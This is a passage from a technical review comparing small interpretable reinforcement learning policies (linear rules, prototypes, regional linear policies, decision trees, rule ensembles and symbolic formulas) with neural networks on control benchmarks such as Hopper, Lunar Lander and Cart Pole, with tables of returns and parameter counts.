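| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 | – |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 | 4,075 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 | 18,165 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 | 7,397 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 | 10,133 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 | – |

The linear policies' largest loss against the neural networks of 2017 was 14% of the return, on HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, they earned almost three times as much as the networks. The radial-basis policies did better than the networks on five of the six tasks. Rajeswaran and colleagues concluded that using simple policies did not significantly reduce performance and that networks should not be the default choice.

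The simple policies compare less favourably with the networks when their actions include the random noise added in training, which their scores above exclude. With the noise left on, the radial-basis policies beat the networks on only three tasks, and the linear policies do so only on Swimmer. The paper does not state whether the network scores include noise.

Since then, networks have improved far more than the simple policies in this table. On HalfCheetah, the linear policy earned 23% of TD7's return and the radial-basis policy 36%. On Ant, they earned 45% and 48%. The gap to TD7 is much smaller on Hopper, where the linear policy earned 90% of TD7's return.

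These percentages are only approximate, because the tasks have changed. The 2017 scores come from the first version of the benchmark, and later versions use a newer physics engine. The policy in the original Ant task observed 111 numbers, including contact forces, while the current one observes 27. Scores also depend on the software and on how researchers report them. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) notes that a newer implementation of PPO outperforms the original on these tasks, and that the newer software's official results give the best test return during training, while the paper's own experiments average the last five tests. Such differences might account for the gap on Hopper, but not for a fourfold gap on HalfCheetah.

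#### Which of these policies are small?

For Hopper, which has 11 observations and three motors, a linear policy has 36 numbers including constants, while the corresponding network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,123. The linear policy's size grows with the number of observations times the number of motors. *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026) lists 376 observations and 17 motors for Humanoid, so a linear policy for that task has 6,409 numbers, which is more than the Hopper network has and too many for anyone to read. It is still smaller than the corresponding Humanoid network, which would have 29,393 numbers because the paper uses the same network layers for all its tasks.

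The radial-basis policies are not small either. Instead of bumps around chosen centres, Rajeswaran and colleagues used features of the form

sin(a random weighted sum of the observations + a random shift).

This amounts to a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays random. In a harder version of the walking task, the best policy had 500 such features. A Walker2d policy of that size has 3,006 trained numbers and 9,000 fixed ones, compared with 5,702 in the usual network. The policy's high returns show that it doesn't need a trained hidden layer, but they give little evidence about policies that a person can follow.

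#### What the scores can and cannot show

If a linear policy earns a high return, the task does not need a network to reach that return. A low return is weaker evidence that a network is needed, because a better linear policy may exist. On Walker2d, the linear policy in the table earned 71% of TD7's return, but the best one that Mania and colleagues found with augmented random search earned well over TD7's return. On HalfCheetah, their best linear policy earned only 37% of TD7's return, either because no linear policy can run as fast as the network or because nobody has found one that does.

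Policies with similar scores can also behave differently. On Humanoid, the bonus for not falling is 5 per step, so a robot can earn 5,000 points just by staying upright for the full 1,000 steps. This bonus could account for most of the linear policy's 6,440 points and the network's 6,482. HalfCheetah has no such bonus, which may be one reason its scores differ so much.

The tasks require little of a policy. Each episode starts with the robot in nearly the same position, and on most tasks it ends if the robot falls. A policy therefore only has to repeat one gait and correct small deviations from it, which is closer to balancing a pole than to swinging one up. Rajeswaran and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can't show which kind of policy control needs in general. When they started some episodes with the robot lying down, a linear policy still got it up and moving forward, but the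 robot walked less efficiently than it did with a network.

*An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) goes further by removing most of the feedback. An oscillator generates a repeating motion for each joint, and a simple controller turns the desired joint positions into torques. The oscillators do not respond to how the robot is moving, and the method has only tens of parameters. Since it can still produce locomotion, forward movement on flat ground is weak evidence that a policy can handle complicated situations.

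Linear policies also do worse when the robots are harder to move. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, used TRPO to train linear policies and networks, 25 times each, on similar robots with heavier bodies in another simulator, PyBullet. The networks did far better, so the good results of 2017 depend partly on the simulator.

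### Prototype states

Akrour and colleagues wanted a policy with more flexibility than a linear one that a person could still inspect. Their policy stores a short list of prototype states, each with an action, and acts according to how close the current state s is to each prototype sᵢ. The closeness is

wᵢ = cᵢ exp(−τ‖s − sᵢ‖²),

where cᵢ is a trained weight and τ a fixed constant. The action is then

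(w₁a₁ + … + w_K a_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K + 1).

Suppose one prototype has a torque of +1 and w = 3, and another has a torque of −1 and w = 1. The policy outputs (3 − 1)/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.4. The extra 1 in the denominator pulls the action towards zero when the state is unlike any prototype, which also lets an observer recognize such states.

The policy resembles a radial-basis policy, but its centres must be states the robot has visited. An engineer can therefore put the simulated robot in each of these prototype states, run the matching action for a few steps and watch what happens. On Hopper, one prototype's action makes the robot push off, another's rotates the ankle in the air and a third's controls the landing.

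On Ant, each prototype takes 37 numbers: 28 for the state, eight for the action and one for the weight. Another eight numbers set the noise during training.

| Policy for Ant | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Linear | 232 |
| 10 prototypes | 378 |
| 20 prototypes | 748 |
| 40 prototypes | 1,488 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 64 | 6,544 |

The policies with the most prototypes (20 on the three simpler tasks and 40 on the four robots) did better than a network trained with PPO on five of the seven tasks, but better than one trained with TRPO on only two. The policies with the fewest prototypes (5 or 10) were much easier to inspect but did worse than both networks on every task. Ten prototypes were enough for Ant to walk consistently, and 40 clearly outperformed both networks, but on Walker2D even 40 only kept the robot standing.

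The smallest policies may have lost return because they were hard to train. When Akrour and colleagues trained policies with ten prototypes, the resulting policies relied mostly on three of them on Hopper and four on HalfCheetah. But when training started with so few prototypes, the robots never learned to walk.

Requiring the prototypes to be real states also lowered return. When training could adjust the prototypes freely and the policies kept exploring for longer, at least one of the two standard training methods earned more return on each of the four robots. However, the prototypes then drifted into impossible poses, with legs passing through each other, and no longer helped to explain the gait. The two versions have the same formula and the same number of parameters, so the lower return in this comparison comes from keeping the policy readable rather than from its small size.

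### Many linear policies, one per region

Another way to extend a linear policy is to divide the states into regions and use a different linear rule in each. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) uses a Voronoi partition, in which each region has a central point and every state follows the rule of the nearest point. The method starts by training one linear rule to imitate a neural policy. It then adds a point with a new rule where the imitation is poor, and merges neighbouring regions whose rules become similar.

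On the continuous version of Mountain Car, where the policy chooses how hard to push, the method's 40 distilled policies had an average return of 93.53. The original network, trained with TD3, averaged 93.48. The distilled policies' returns varied more, from 71 to 95, but they always reached the goal. The best policy had 32 regions, each with two coordinates and three numbers for its rule, for a total of 160 numbers.

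A single linear policy can solve Mountain Car by pushing in the direction of motion, so the result above does not show that the task needs 32 linear rules. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) copied networks into single linear policies for Mountain Car and a pole-balancing task, and lost little return on either. However, their policies have one weighted sum for each possible action, and they divided the force into 50 levels for Mountain Car and 100 for the pole. The pole-balancing policy therefore has 500 numbers, compared with four in the LQR controller.

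The regional policies lost more on a simple navigation task, where the agent has to reach a corner while avoiding a pit in the middle of a square. The network's average return was 16.6, and the distilled policies' was 12.7. The median fell less, from 17.0 to 15.4, because most of the loss came from episodes with very low returns, some of which ended in the pit. A small imitation error matters little in open space, but near the pit it can make the agent fall in.

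The group's next method addresses this with the critic from the network's training. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) adds regions where the critic predicts a low return for the linear rule's action. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

| Task | TD3 network | Regional linear policies | Number of regions |
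|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 4 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 93.7 | 90.8 | 6 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 161.8 | 154.8 | 56 |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 117 |

On Mountain Car, the policies kept 97% of the network's return with about six regions. One run with a coarser setting produced only three, and its rules for the force are short enough to print:

- far left: −8.972x + 30.034v − 6.660
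- middle: −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567
- right: 1.000

If the car starts at rest at x = −0.5, the middle rule gives a force of −0.64, so the car first backs up the left slope. Further up, the far-left rule switches from pushing left to pushing right. As the car comes back down, its positive velocity makes the middle rule push right too, and on the right slope the policy uses full force until the car reaches the goal. A reader can follow this policy in a few minutes.

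On Lunar Lander, the 4% loss is smaller than the variation between runs. But the TD3 network scored below 200, Gymnasium's threshold for a solved episode, so matching it was not a demanding test.

On Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot with 24 observations and four motors, the regional policies lost 28% of the network's return. Adding regions didn't fix this, since a version that chose new regions at random ended up with 364 and had a return of only 195. The policies were also larger than a typical small network. Each region takes 24 numbers for its central point and 100 for its rule, so 117 regions need about 14,500 numbers, more than twice as many as a network with two hidden layers of 64. The regions are also hard to describe, because where one ends depends on the positions of all its neighbours in 24 dimensions.

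## How much return do decision trees, rule sets and formulas give up?

A decision tree also divides the states into regions, but these are much easier to describe than those of a Voronoi partition because each border is a threshold on one observation. One region might be "leaning right and falling slowly". The simplest trees store one fixed action per region. This doesn't lower the return when the agent chooses from a short list of actions, but it can when the action is continuous, such as a torque or a steering angle.

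### Why fixed actions make control jerky

The swing-up policy in the previous section applies a torque of −10θ − 2ω near the top. The angle term falls from 2 at θ = −0.2 to −2 at θ = 0.2. A tree that copies only this term with eight leaves of equal width changes the torque in steps of 0.5. The leaves on either side of upright hold 0.25 and −0.25, so the torque changes sign whenever the rod crosses the vertical, and the rod keeps twitching instead of coming to rest.

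Within a leaf, the torque is wrong by up to 0.25. Halving this error takes twice as many leaves, four times as many if the tree also has to split on velocity, and sixteen times as many with Cart Pole's four state variables. The twitching barely lowers the pendulum's reward, because a torque of 0.25 subtracts only 0.00006 per step, but it would wear out a real motor faster.

A linear leaf holds a formula instead of a fixed action, so a single one represents the rule above exactly with two weights. The action can still jump where two leaves meet, unless both formulas give the same value along the border.

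For some problems, a tree with linear leaves can represent the best controller exactly. *Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws* (2025) proves that an oblique tree of finite depth with linear leaves can reproduce the region-by-region rules of model predictive control with a linear model. In its experiments, trees trained on sampled states controlled as well as the original controller and computed each action much faster, though such trees can be too large to read.

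### Hard tests, soft gradients

As described earlier, actor-critic methods have trouble training an ordinary tree, because a small change to a threshold rarely changes the action. One solution is a soft tree, in which each test outputs a value between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b))).

Here x is the list of observations, w their weights, b the threshold and α the steepness. The action is an average over all the leaves, weighted by the values along each path. Every number now has a useful gradient, but the tree is no longer readable, because every test uses every observation and every leaf affects every action.

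Earlier methods fully trained a soft tree, then hardened it by keeping one observation per test and turning each test into a yes or no. Paleja and colleagues found that this can ruin the policy. On Inverted Pendulum, where a moving cart must balance a pole and the highest possible return is 1,000, the soft tree scored 1,000 and the hardened tree scored 5. On Lunar Lander, the return fell from 226 to −452.

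Their own method, interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs), hardens the tree every time it computes an action, even during training:

1. In each test, keep only the observation with the largest weight, ignoring signs.
2. Answer the test with yes or no, and follow a single path to a leaf.
3. In the leaf, keep only the few observations with the highest importance scores. The engineer decides how many.
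4. Compute the action as a weighted sum of those observations plus a constant.

The paper gives an example of a test with two observations, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, weights of 2 and 1, and b = 1. The first weight is larger, so the test becomes 2x₁ − 1 > 0, or x₁ > 0.5, and the answer is yes. When the method computes gradients, it replaces the yes with the soft value 0.95, which changes when the threshold moves. It also replaces the choice of observation with soft shares of 0.73 and 0.27 for the two weights. The unused weight therefore keeps changing during training and may later become the larger one.

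These are not the true gradients of the hard tree, so only experiments can show whether the method works. The method is sensitive to details. When Paleja and colleagues added random noise to the choices, a common variant of the technique, the return of trees with two observations per leaf fell from 258 to 162 on Lunar Lander and from 459 to −561 on a lane-keeping task. The noise did not change which policies the trees could represent, so the entire loss came from training.

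The paper includes a Lunar Lander tree with eight leaves, in which each formula uses one observation. One path applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is positive. The tree then sets the main engine to 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × angle − 0.5. Such a rule is easy to follow, but trees of this kind averaged a return of 190, below the threshold of 200 for a successful landing.

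Paleja and colleagues also prove that ICCTs with enough leaves can approximate any continuous policy as closely as desired. The proof does not show how closely a tree with only eight leaves can approximate one.

### Trees and networks of matching size

A small tree and a large network differ in both size and policy class, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. To separate the two, Paleja and colleagues trained three MLPs for each task. The large one has 67,000 to 83,000 weights. The medium one has about as many weights as the tree has parameters during training, including those the finished tree doesn't use. The small one has about as many weights as the finished tree has parameters in use.

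All of the policies were trained with soft actor-critic, in five runs each. The tasks are Inverted Pendulum, Lunar Lander, steering along a curving lane, and controlling one car among simulated drivers so that traffic flows smoothly. The traffic tasks take place on a single-lane ring (44 observations), a multi-lane ring (66) and a figure-8 road (28), and have more observations than most tasks discussed so far. The table shows average returns.

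| Policy | Inverted Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, fixed actions | 984 | 192.4 | 374 | 120.5 | 1,272 | 1,004 |
| Tree, 1 observation per leaf | 1,000 | 190.1 | 438 | 121.6 | 1,270 | 1,072 |
| Tree, 2 observations per leaf | 1,000 | 258.4 | 459 | 121.9 | 1,280 | 1,089 |
| Tree, all observations in each leaf | 1,000 | 300.5 | 477 | 120.7 | 1,249 | 994 |
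| Small MLP | 1,000 | 231.6 | 475 | 121.8 | 646 | 868 |
| Medium MLP | 1,000 | 288.7 | 468 | 121.8 | 1,240 | 1,078 |
| Large MLP | 1,000 | 298.5 | 478 | 121.7 | 1,012 | 1,104 |

The next table gives the sizes of some of these policies. Paleja and colleagues count three numbers per test instead of the two used earlier in this report.

| Policy | Inverted Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure-8 |
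|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, fixed actions | 125 | 157 | 61 | 61 | 77 | 61 |
| Tree, 2 observations per leaf | 29 | 101 | 125 | 125 | 205 | 125 |
| Tree, all observations in each leaf | 13 | 165 | 253 | 765 | 2,189 | 509 |
| Small MLP | 79 | 110 | 127 | 151 | 221 | 103 |
| Medium MLP | 121 | 222 | 407 | 709 | 3,266 | 1,021 |

Comparing the small MLP with the large one shows the effect of size alone. Size made hardly any difference on Inverted Pendulum, lane keeping or the single-lane ring, so a small tree loses little return because of its size on those tasks. On Lunar Lander and the figure-8 road, the small MLP earned 22% and 21% less return than the large one.

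The small MLP and the tree that uses two observations per leaf are similar in size, so comparing them shows the effect of the policy class. The tree's return was almost twice the MLP's on the multi-lane ring and 25% higher on the figure-8 road. The tree was also ahead on Lunar Lander, but by less than the uncertainty in the MLP's average. It fell behind only on lane keeping, by 3%. An engineer limited to one or two hundred parameters would usually get a higher return from a tree than from an MLP on these tasks.

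The small MLPs may have done poorly because of training problems rather than a lack of capacity. Their returns on the two harder traffic tasks varied widely between runs, with standard errors of 151 and 101, compared with 7 and 22 for the trees. Some runs must therefore have scored well above the average.

In the paper's abstract, the trees lead by up to 33% in driving. That figure matches the tree's lead on the multi-lane ring over the average of all three MLPs, two of which trained unreliably there. Its lead over the medium MLP is 3%. The reported 300- to 600-fold reduction in size is relative to the large MLP. The medium MLP is about 16 times the size of the tree with two observations per leaf.

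Fixed actions reduced the trees' returns most on Lunar Lander and lane keeping, where they were 36% and 22% lower than the large MLP's. On Inverted Pendulum, a tree needed 32 leaves to reach a return of 984 with fixed actions, but only two to reach 1,000 with linear formulas. This task can't be used to compare good policies, because so many reach the maximum.

On Lunar Lander, the return rises steadily with the number of observations per leaf, and only trees that use all eight match the large MLP. Adding leaves also raises the return, but only slightly when Paleja and colleagues kept two observations per leaf and went from 2 leaves to 32. On the multi-lane ring and the figure-8 road, however, trees that use every observation did worse than trees that use two. Setting the extra weights to zero would have let them do at least as well, so the shortfall comes from training.

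So no single kind of tree matched the best MLP on every task. The claim that trees match networks depends on choosing the best kind of tree for each task.

#### A motorway

The researchers also trained policies for the simulated stretch of I-94 used in their user study. The car has to join the motorway, cross it quickly and leave by the last exit. The policy observes 19 quantities and controls acceleration and steering. The table covers ten test episodes per policy.

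| Policy | Numbers | Average return | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, 1 observation each | 15 | 879 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 leaves, 2 observations each | 23 | 900 | 7 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 observation each | 33 | 859 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 observations each | 49 | 911 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, 1 observation each | 69 | 872 | 9 |
| Small MLP | 46 | 907 | 13 |
| Medium MLP | 862 | 901 | 0 |
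| Large MLP | 71,426 | 897 | 3 |

The best tree and the best MLP differed by less than half a percent in return. The number of unsafe lane changes varied far more, and the small MLP made 13 of them while earning the second-highest return. Only the large MLP braked hard enough to count as a collision, and it did so once. Paleja and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted, but one event in ten episodes is weak evidence. On a model of the I-280 in California, which has 119,347 cars at full traffic density, two of the trees earned clearly more than any of the three MLPs, again over ten episodes.

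### A tree that pruned itself to one leaf

The engineer has to fix the size of an ICCT before training. *SPLIT-PO* (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, lets training choose the size by giving each test an on-off switch. When a switch is off, the policy skips that test and always takes the right-hand branch. Training subtracts a small penalty for every switch that is on, so a test stays on only if it adds enough return to outweigh the penalty. Like ICCT's tests, the switches are hard when computing the action and soft when computing gradients.

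The thesis compares SPLIT-PO with its own version of ICCT because the original code could not be run. The table shows returns on Lunar Lander, with the original results of Paleja and colleagues in the last column.

| Observations per leaf | SPLIT-PO | Leaves left | ICCT, thesis version, 8 leaves | ICCT, original, 8 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 3 | 107 | 190 |
| 2 | 245 | 1 | 78 | 258 |
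| 3 | 248 | 3 | 257 | 276 |
| All 8 | 285 | 1 | 279 | 301 |

The tree in the last row has only one leaf, so it is a linear policy, apart from a function that keeps the action within its limits. It has nine numbers for each of the two engine controls, 18 in total. The thesis presents it as a compact tree that nearly matches an MLP, which scored 287, and counts 221 parameters because it includes the tests that training switched off. With two observations per control, six numbers were enough for a return of 245.

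A Lunar Lander policy apparently needs to use several observations at once but does not need several regions. This would explain why Paleja and colleagues gained so little from extra leaves. The regional linear policies in the previous section, which used 56 regions on this task, were therefore probably far larger than necessary.

Returns can depend heavily on implementation. With two observations per leaf, the two versions of ICCT train the same class of policy at the same size, yet one scored 78 and the other 258. Hellouin de Menibus had ten weeks for the project and mentions limited tuning and occasional unstable training. The returns are averages over 50 test seeds, which measure how much a policy's return varies between episodes but not how much results vary between training runs.

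The SPLIT-PO trees also took longer to learn than the MLP, despite having far fewer parameters. They needed about 500 episodes on Inverted Pendulum, compared with 350 for the MLP, and more than 1,000 on Lunar Lander, compared with about 750.

### Copying a network and pruning the copy

Another way to get a tree is to train a network and fit a tree to its actions, but the tree can be much larger than the task requires. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten networks into trees with fixed actions and up to 1,024 leaves.

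| Task | Actions | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | discrete | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | discrete | −84 | −86 |
| Mountain Car | discrete | −101 | −102 |
| Lunar Lander | discrete | 149 | 233 |
| Mountain Car | continuous | 94 | 94 |
| Swimmer | continuous | 355 | 355 |
| Pendulum | continuous | −174 | −207 |
| Lunar Lander | continuous | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | continuous | 8,898 | 5,023 |
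| Walker2d | continuous | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost little with discrete actions, as expected. On the discrete version of Lunar Lander, the tree did much better than the network it copied, which Ringer and Tokic attribute to overfitting in the network. The difference on the pendulum is small compared with the spread of the tree's returns, which was 212.

The losses on the walking robots are large, 44% on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is probably the cause. But a full tree for HalfCheetah's six motors already has about 8,200 numbers, and it earned no more than the linear policies with 102 weights that Mania and colleagues trained by random search. On Walker2d, several of the linear policies described earlier earned more than twice as much as the tree. The versions of the tasks differ, but fixed actions seem to suit these robots badly, however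 many a tree can store.

The size of a copied tree is also a poor guide to how complex a policy the task needs. On Mountain Car, the tree grew to as many as 340 leaves, although a single test on the velocity solves the problem. The other leaves reproduce details of the network's behaviour.

#### Removing the branches a policy rarely uses

To shrink these trees, Ringer and Tokic tried limiting the depth and merging branches whose training examples mostly agree. Their most successful method on most tasks also measures the return as it goes:

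1. Run the policy and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes, and merge neighbouring leaves that hold the same action.
3. Measure the return of the smaller tree.
4. If the return has fallen too far, undo the change, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

The return check is necessary because a rarely visited branch can be the one that keeps a lander from tipping over. The check preserves that branch only if the lander starts to tip during the test episodes. A branch for an emergency that doesn't occur in those episodes will appear useless by both visit count and return, so the method will remove it.

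The curve for the continuous version of Lunar Lander is far from smooth:

| Leaves | Average return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 769 | 230.6 | 110.2 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves earned an average return of 206, more than the tree with 126 leaves, and removing one more leaf lowered the average by 38 points. Some of this is noise, since a few bad landings can change the average a lot. The high score that makes the 32-leaf tree the obvious choice may be partly due to lucky test episodes, so an engineer should test the tree again on new episodes before relying on that score.

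Two of the trees that Paleja and colleagues trained on this task also have 32 leaves with fixed actions. One learned directly from reward and averaged 192. The other learned to imitate a network's actions in the states the tree itself reached, and averaged 185. Three quite different training methods therefore produced averages of 185 to 206, well below the 258 of a tree with eight linear leaves that use two observations each. This suggests, but does not prove, that most of the loss comes from the fixed actions rather than from training.

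*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) also copies networks with continuous actions, but its trees have oblique tests and linear leaves. Good oblique tests are hard to find because there are infinitely many weighted sums to choose from. ORCAID starts from random ones, improves them by small changes, and then uses backward elimination, which normally means dropping variables one at a time while the fit remains good. Finally, it merges adjacent leaves to reduce the number of rules. The researchers report that the extracted rules perform well with few parameters and can be used to improve the original network.

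### Rules that add up

In a decision tree, exactly one leaf applies to each state. In a rule ensemble, several rules can apply at once, and the policy adds up their weights. For Cart Pole, the score for pushing right might be:

- +3 if the pole leans right by more than 2 degrees
- +2 if the pole is falling to the right
- +1 if the pole leans right and the cart is left of centre.

If the pole leans 3 degrees to the right and is falling that way, with the cart right of centre, the score is 5.

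Summing the outputs of rules is an efficient way to approximate a linear policy. To divide each of four variables into eight levels, an ensemble of these rules needs seven thresholds per variable, or 28 rules, while a tree that distinguishes every combination needs 8⁴ = 4,096 leaves. But to find one action, a reader has to check all 28 rules in the ensemble and make only 12 comparisons in the tree.

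*Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses one rule ensemble per action to estimate the future return, and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Training keeps the number of rules fixed by repeatedly dropping the rule with the smallest weight, refitting the others, and adding the rule that best explains the remaining error, until the error stops falling. On seven classic tasks, these ensembles matched or exceeded standard methods including PPO.

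An estimate of future return is harder to learn than a rule for acting, as the earlier toy problem with a one-neuron actor showed. The next method from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), described in *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the rules for the actor but uses a neural network for the critic. They again tested seven environments, including more complex ones, and report that the method matched or exceeded representative neural and symbolic methods.

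### Searching for a formula

A formula poses a different problem, because a search has to find both its structure and its constants. A computer can write a formula as a list of symbols, with each operation before its inputs. For example, "+, ×, c₁, sin θ, ×, c₂, ω" stands for c₁ sin θ + c₂ ω. The search builds the list one symbol at a time and stops when every operation has its inputs. It then tunes c₁ and c₂, usually by changing them and measuring the return again.

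The number of possible structures grows very quickly with the number of inputs. For the pendulum, suppose each operation is +, −, × or ÷, and each input is a constant or one of the three observations. There are then about 3.7 million structures with five inputs and about 8.9 billion with seven, as in the formula of Cyranka and colleagues printed near the start. Many are duplicates, such as a + b and b + a, but there are still far too many to try them all.

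*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* guides the search for formulas with a recurrent neural network, which gives a probability for each next symbol based on the symbols so far. The method, deep symbolic policy, samples a batch of formulas, measures their returns, and adjusts the network to make the best ones more likely. It ignores the rest of the batch because the goal is to find one excellent formula rather than raise the average return. The method uses the network only to generate formulas, so the finished policy contains no network.

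With several motors, the search would have to find several formulas at once. Two formulas with seven inputs each allow 8.9 billion squared combinations, and a good formula for one motor scores badly if the other motor is poorly controlled. Deep symbolic policy instead first trains an ordinary neural policy to control all the motors. It then searches for a formula for one motor while the neural policy controls the others, fixes that formula and moves on to the next motor. The search scores each formula by its return, not by how closely it copies the network. But the early formulas have to work alongside the network's actions, so the final policy probably depends on how the network moves.

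Across eight tasks, the formulas had a better average rank and normalised return than seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms, though they may still have done worse on individual tasks. The search also keeps the best of a great many policies, so a fair comparison should give the networks several attempts too. On the pendulum, the method's formula tied with a large network in the independent test described at the start. This formula divides a weighted sum of sin θ and ω by cos θ, so the effect of velocity reverses when the pendulum passes the horizontal, as in the formula of Cyranka and colleagues.

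Later methods try to reduce the computation the search needs. *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* uses gradients to adjust one large expression instead of trying separate formulas, and it needs no trained network to start from. In *Interpretable Policy Extraction with Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a neural policy together with a program that fits formulas.

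### Which tasks show a loss

The table lists the clearest comparisons between trees and networks. A loss of "none" means the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the returns.

| Task | Tree | Loss against the large network | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 2 linear leaves | none | 5 runs, but many policies reach the maximum |
| Single-lane ring | 16 leaves, 2 observations each | none | 5 runs, 3 sizes of MLP |
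| Mountain Car, continuous | up to 1,024 fixed actions | none | 1 network |
| Figure-8 | 16 leaves, 2 observations each | none | 5 runs, 3 sizes of MLP |
| Lane keeping | 16 leaves, 2 observations each | 4% | 5 runs, 3 sizes of MLP |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 8 leaves, 2 observations each | 13% | 5 runs, 3 sizes of MLP |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 8 leaves, all observations | none | 5 runs, 3 sizes of MLP |
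| HalfCheetah | up to 1,024 fixed actions | 44% | 1 network |
| Walker2d | up to 1,024 fixed actions | 54% | 1 network |

Trees lose little or nothing when the task has one or two actions and the leaves can hold formulas. The large losses were measured on robots with six motors, but those trees had a fixed action in each leaf and learned by copying a network. Paleja and colleagues tested linear leaves only on tasks with at most two actions, so their results don't show whether such leaves would close the gap on a walking robot.

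Even with enough training runs, the comparison depends on how good the network is. On continuous Lunar Lander, the networks in the studies described so far had average returns of 162, 262, 287 and 298.5. A tree with a return of 200 would score 24% above the weakest network and 33% below the strongest.

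## Is the loss caused by the policy class or by how it is trained?

If a small tree gets less reward than a network, a better tree of the same size may still exist. Finding one proves that training caused part of the loss. On the standard small tasks, that part is often large. It accounts for most of the loss in the worst results on Cart Pole and the pendulum, and at least about a quarter on Lunar Lander.

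Distillation trains a tree to imitate a neural policy, called the expert, while direct training uses the reward. Both can miss good trees, but for different reasons.

### Imitating an expert

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning. The researcher runs the expert, records its action in each state, and fits a tree to these records by ordinary supervised learning. The tree learns only from states that the expert visits. A mistake can take it to states that are missing from the records, where its actions are little better than guesses, so one mistake can lead to more. Suppose a tree makes a mistake on 1% of steps in an episode of 200. It acts wrongly on two steps on average if it recovers at once each time, but spends an average of 114 steps off course if it never recovers.

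Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this problem with DAgger (dataset aggregation), which they introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It collects data in the states that the imitator itself reaches:

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up what the expert would have done in each of those states.
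4. Add these records to all the earlier ones, fit a new tree, and return to step 2.

The expert has to be available throughout training. This is easy if the expert is a network but tedious if it is a person.

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. In Cart Pole, however, either push is fine while the pole stands upright, but a wrong push when it is about to fall ends the episode. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore weight each state by the cost of the worst possible mistake there:

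weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

VIPER follows the same loop as DAgger but draws the training examples in proportion to the weight V(s) − min_a Q(s, a). V(s) is the return from state s if the expert stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the return if the agent takes action a first and the expert then takes over. If V is 100 in two states, and the worst action lowers the return to 99 in the first and 20 in the second, the second state has 80 times the weight of the first. At the end, VIPER keeps the best of the trees it has fitted.

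Bastani and colleagues describe a task in which the expert earns T, the number of steps in the episode, and the learner must choose between two policies, "always left" and "always right". "Always left" agrees with the expert on all but about one step, but it misses the turn that leads to the reward and earns nothing. "Always right" disagrees far more often and earns almost T. Training that minimises the number of disagreements therefore selects "always left", but it would select "always right" if it weighted each disagreement by the reward lost.

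VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes (tests and leaves), about a tenth as many as DAgger's. VIPER's trees earned perfect scores on Cart Pole and on a version of Pong that supplies positions and speeds instead of images.

VIPER's weighting seems to matter less for trees small enough to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared VIPER with unweighted imitation on a longer version of Cart Pole, where the maximum return is 500. VIPER scored 457 against 446 with trees of depth 5, and 480 against 476 at depth 8. On Lunar Lander, VIPER did slightly worse than unweighted imitation at both depths.

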